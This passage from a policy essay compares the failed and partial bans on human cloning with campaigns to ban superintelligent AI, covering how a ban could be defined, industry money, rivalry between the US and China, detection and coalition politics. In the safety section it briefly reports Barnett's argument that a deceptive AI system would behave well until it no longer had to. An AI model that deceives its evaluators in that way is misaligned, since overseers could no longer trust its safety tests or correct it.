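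Scientists did argue about cloning in the 1970s, but nobody cloned a mammal from an adult's cell until Dolly, and Congress never banned the cloning of people. Tegmark's argument also requires that cloning would have been very profitable, since otherwise the example can't show that people will give up profit. That is even more doubtful, because each of the million clones would need a woman willing to carry it, and nobody has found many customers for even one.

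By then, Barnett had co-founded a company that aims to automate jobs. Three weeks before that interview, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, conceded that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample" to their view that people can't choose which technologies to develop. They called it a weak counterexample, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They argued that societies never forgo a technology that quickly gives its users an overwhelming advantage.

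The essay is probably right about cloning, but its general rule is hard to test. It sets nuclear power aside because coal and gas can replace it, and cloning because its benefits come slowly. With enough such exceptions, no technology that people gave up could count against the rule. The conclusion also serves an obvious interest, since the essay ends by advertising for engineers to "accelerate the inevitable".

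Karpf reads the history differently in *The myth of technological inevitability*, which revisits what Wired magazine printed about cloning between 1997 and 2002. One cover showed a blonde girl who was supposedly a clone born in 1999. Another, in February 2001, carried the promise that somebody would clone a human within twelve months. The head of a company that held a patent claim on part of the technique said that it was "too bloody easy" and that someone had probably done it already. Karpf concludes that calling a technology inevitable is a way to avoid defending it on its merits, and he thinks people who promise AGI do the same.

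The failure of cloning is a good reason to distrust confident predictions. But Karpf says cloning failed because breakthroughs need large laboratories and a lot of money, private investors won't pay for uncertain research, and governments had refused to. Private investors have put far more money into AI than any cloner ever raised. If Karpf is right about why cloning failed, we should expect AI to keep advancing unless somebody stops it.

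### Can a law say what it forbids?

A cloning law can describe a physical act, such as placing a cloned embryo in a uterus. Kass listed this precision among the reasons cloning would be easy to ban. Superintelligence, however, is a level of ability, and nobody can measure it until somebody has built the system.

Dean Ball pressed this point when he debated Tegmark in late 2025. In the transcript, Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he describes an AI that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and reasons better than any lawyer. He expects something like it by about 2030, without the dangers that worry Tegmark, but a law against superintelligence might ban it anyway. He adds that researchers can't learn whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would end up giving some approved group a monopoly.

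Tegmark answered that a law need not define superintelligence. It could list harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that a new system would not cause them. Ball replied that a regulator for something so general would have very broad powers, and that established interests would use it against AI that merely displaced workers. Tegmark agreed that this could become very political. His proposal would replace the ban with a licensing system, which is easier to write into law but isn't quite what the signatories of his institute's statement asked for.

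Another solution is to restrict something measurable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, propose an agreement that would limit both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. The agreement would use computation as a proxy for danger, as laws on genome editing use pregnancy. Pregnancy will remain necessary to produce a child unless someone builds an artificial womb, but better algorithms will let developers do more with the same computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

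A technology can be banned before it exists. Germany outlawed heritable changes to human beings in 1990, 28 years before anyone produced a gene-edited baby. The simpler objection in the subtitle of Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, "You can’t ban something that doesn’t exist," is therefore wrong. But the German law worked because everybody knew what act it described, so the lack of a precise definition does count against a ban on superintelligence.

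### Money and demand

Kass thought the United States could ban cloning because few people wanted it and companies had invested little. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars to improve their systems slightly, according to Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026). This is the largest difference between the two technologies, and it makes an AI ban much harder to win.

Borretti thinks a ban is still possible. He points out that rich countries gave up most of the benefits of nuclear power and have made it hard even to build houses, because they care more about harm than about gains. He also argues that the wealth from superintelligence would not reach us, since people would no longer be needed in the economy that produced it. The second argument is good if it's true, but investors may not believe it. And nuclear power lost much of its support after accidents that everybody could see.

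Even people who want limits on AI disagree about how much influence the industry's money buys. Borretti says AI companies have little political power to resist regulation, while Tegmark told Ball that AI lobbyists in Washington outnumber those for drugs and fossil fuels combined. Even if Tegmark's count is correct, it doesn't show that the lobbyists win, but opponents of cloning never faced a lobby of that size. The scientists and biotechnology firms who fought them in 1998 were defending research cloning and were happy to see cloned babies banned.

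Demand favours the campaigners a little more than investment does. Tegmark asked his audience in Lisbon who wanted AI that could cure diseases, and many people raised their hands. When he asked who wanted AI that would make humanity obsolete, nobody did. The second question was hardly a fair test, since few people would say yes to it, but people do seem to want useful AI tools far more than AI that would replace humanity.

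It is less clear whether a law could separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues compare a cleaner who has a better vacuum with a robot that cleans the room alone. The cleaner can be in only one room at a time, while a factory can make robots for a thousand rooms. They infer that customers who want help with their work will eventually pay for a machine that replaces the worker. Customers who buy AI tools also fund research on AI replacements far more than buyers of cloned sheep funded research on human cloning. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need to interrupt a line of products that customers already buy. The failure to restrict enhancement drugs is a closer precedent for that than the taboo on human cloning.

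### Rivalry between states

In his 2023 essay, Barnett compared AI to tax havens, which survive because any one country can profit by undercutting the rest. He thought a country that broke an AI agreement might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Even if he exaggerated, the incentive to cheat is far stronger than it was for cloning, because no government expected cloning to help a neighbour defeat it in a war.

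There are fewer countries to persuade, however. Borretti counts only the United States and China as in the race, so an agreement between them would matter more than any vote in the UN General Assembly. He and Tegmark believe that China's leaders would not want a machine that could take power from them. Tegmark repeats a story from Elon Musk, who says he told senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would run China in place of the Communist Party. Tegmark adds that China issued its first AI regulations about a month later. The story is second-hand, and the regulations may have had nothing to do with Musk.

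Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. But a government that stopped alone would still face the danger from its rival's AI, and would also have lost the race. Miotti's argument is therefore a good reason for both countries to sign a treaty that each can check, but it gives either one little reason to stop first. It also assumes that leaders are convinced of the danger. A government that thought the danger small might accept it in return for military dominance.

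Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposal because the parties don't trust each other. Heninger's list includes a case without verification, in which the Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them.

### Detection

Frontier AI is, for now, far easier for its opponents to detect than a cloned or edited embryo, which a clinic can hide, as He Jiankui's case showed. It needs enormous data centres, and Heninger notes that only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. Borretti adds that so few people can advance the field that they keep moving between the same companies.

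Inspectors who know where a data centre is would still need access to its machines or records to learn what it is training. Finding this out is technically hard, but easier than searching every fertility clinic.

The advantage may not last, because of the falling costs that Barnett described. Copying makes the problem worse, because someone who evades an AI ban could give the result to thousands of people in an afternoon. A doctor who evades a cloning ban produces one child after nine months and has to start again for another. A cloning ban can therefore fail occasionally and still do most of what its supporters want, but a ban on a dangerous AI has to work nearly every time.

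Heninger replies that innovation is easier to prevent than proliferation, because once a technology exists, others can see that it works and copy the design. This is a reason to act early. It also suggests that governments would have to restrict some research, as Scher and colleagues propose. Barnett pointed out that researchers can improve algorithms with small experiments and shared papers, so policing this work would restrict what most people consider free speech. None of the American cloning bills required anything similar.

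### Insiders and outsiders

The AI campaigners have stronger material than the campaigners against transhumanism had in one respect. The enthusiasts whom Kass and the Center for Genetics and Society quoted were mostly commentators. Watson was famous and Stock ran a university programme, but neither controlled a company that was about to make designed children. Musk owns an AI company, and Andreessen invests in the industry. When people with that much control say they would welcome a successor to humanity, their statements are better evidence of what may happen than anything an Extropian wrote on an email list.

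But most of the people who run the companies give a different reason for building superintelligence. Tegmark says that he has known the chief executives for years and that they usually tell him in private that superintelligence is more or less inevitable, and so dangerous that only they can build it safely. This is only his account, but he has no reason to make his opponents sound more reasonable. If it is accurate, they are driven by fear of one another, which quoting Sutton does nothing to address, and a law that bound them all might suit some of them.

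Tegmark also told The World that Sam Altman had written in favour of merging with machines, and objected that nobody had asked whether his two-year-old son wanted to merge. Such a merger is a transhumanist hope, and is much closer than AI succession to what Fukuyama opposed. Advocates of merging, unlike advocates of succession, can also reply that people could decline, although those who did might find it hard to compete.

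The other difference is who gives the warnings. During the cloning debate, most scientists who spoke up defended research, and the critics were philosophers, lawyers and clergy. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published a commentary that calls the scientists who warn of extinction from AI "neither outsiders nor doom mongers". A legislator who knows nothing about AI has more reason to take seriously the warnings of people who invented it than a collection of remarks by people who hope it will replace us.

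### Whether safety is enough

Kass thought safety was a poor basis for a cloning ban because the danger would pass. So far he has been wrong. The FDA still objects on safety grounds, while every federal bill based on broader objections has failed.

A safety-based ban on superintelligence might last longer still. A clinic could show that cloning had become safe by producing many healthy monkeys. Barnett doubted that developers could meet a similar standard for AI within decades, perhaps centuries, because a deceptive system would behave well until it no longer had to. He meant this as an objection to a pause, but for someone who wants a long pause, it means that safety concerns can already justify the kind of lasting ban that Kass hoped to justify by appealing to human nature.

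RUSI's commentary argues only from the risk of extinction. It cites the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. Nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence that most experts accept. The comparison doesn't depend on what anyone at an AI company believes about the future of humanity.

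People disagree enormously about the danger of AI, which weakens the safety argument. Asked for the chance of catastrophe, Tegmark said there was an over 90% chance that we would lose control without regulation. Ball said about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he doesn't take the question seriously. The two sides in the cloning debate were not this far apart on the dangers of cloning a baby. But if a campaigner can't persuade Ball that superintelligence is dangerous, showing him that Sutton would be content with the result is unlikely to persuade him either. And legislators don't need to share Tegmark's estimate to want a safety test. Hardin reports that 73% of Americans supported robust regulation of AI in a poll by Tegmark's institute.

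Some people do need a broader argument. Borretti would oppose even a superintelligence that did what it was told, because a state that no longer needed its citizens' work would have little reason to look after them, and citizens could no longer threaten to strike. He thinks laws and institutions would not help, because nobody would have the power to enforce them. His argument is about power, like Annas's fear of what posthumans would do to everybody else, and it applies whether the people in charge are successionists or ordinary politicians.

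### Joining a popular ban to a disputed one

The attempt to outlaw research cloning along with cloned babies helped to stop a ban in Congress and again at the United Nations. By contrast, rules on heritable genome editing, most of which apply only to pregnancies, spread widely. This is fairly good evidence that narrower bans are more likely to succeed, though the two failures are not independent, because the Bush administration demanded the total ban in both places.

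The lesson has limits. A narrow bill failed in the House in 2007 because opponents of embryo research would not vote for a law that permitted it. Seven states banned both kinds of cloning, presumably because the anti-abortion side had enough votes there. Combining a popular ban with a disputed one is dangerous mainly where each side can block the other, as in the US Senate most of the time and in any negotiation between Washington and Beijing.

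The AI campaigners' coalition could split in a similar way. In his debate with Ball, Tegmark explained why different people had signed the 2025 statement. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw the loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders disliked the prospect of workers living on handouts. Religious leaders thought superintelligence was an insult to human dignity, and some were offended by jokes in San Francisco about building a god out of sand.

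These people can all agree that nobody should build a superintelligence yet. They would probably disagree about whether people should be allowed to upload their minds, live for 300 years, or use AI to replace lorry drivers. A bill on any of those questions might lose part of the coalition, as Rifkin's petition lost signatories once they understood what it would prohibit. The Pro-Human AI Declaration takes a small risk of this kind by criticising people who would alter humanity as well as those who would replace it. But that passage prohibits nothing, so a signatory who hopes to live for centuries can ignore it more easily than a scientist could ignore the prison sentences in the cloning bills.

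Tegmark seems to have drawn the same conclusion. He told Ball that he would be very happy to start with a single light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the government, and leave the rest for later. France and Germany planned a similar approach to cloning at the United Nations, but the second round of talks never happened. People who want an AI law to cover more than safety will probably have to wait a long time.

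### Publicity for the other side

There is much less evidence that attacking a movement helps it. The main evidence is the attention transhumanism got after Fukuyama's article in Foreign Policy, and no membership figures show an effect.

Wired's treatment of cloning suggests that publicity may not matter much when the public dislikes the product. The cloners got two covers of a fashionable magazine and a sympathetic essay by Microsoft's chief technology officer. That was more publicity than any critic gave the transhumanists, and hardly anybody came to want a clone. But believing that AI should succeed us doesn't require anyone to have a baby or buy anything, so the idea could spread more easily than cloning did.

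The AI case also differs in how much publicity critics can give the people they oppose. Fukuyama could introduce readers to transhumanism, but Musk is already well known. Sutton is less famous outside his field, so campaigners who quote him to large audiences may bring him new readers, some of whom will like his ideas.

Attacks can also make powerful people disown an idea, as Dario Amodei did in the quarrel over handover. Transhumanists in 2004 had much less to lose by defending their ideas, and Bostrom did so within weeks. A poll that asked people about AI succession before and after a widely read attack on it would be better evidence than any of these examples.
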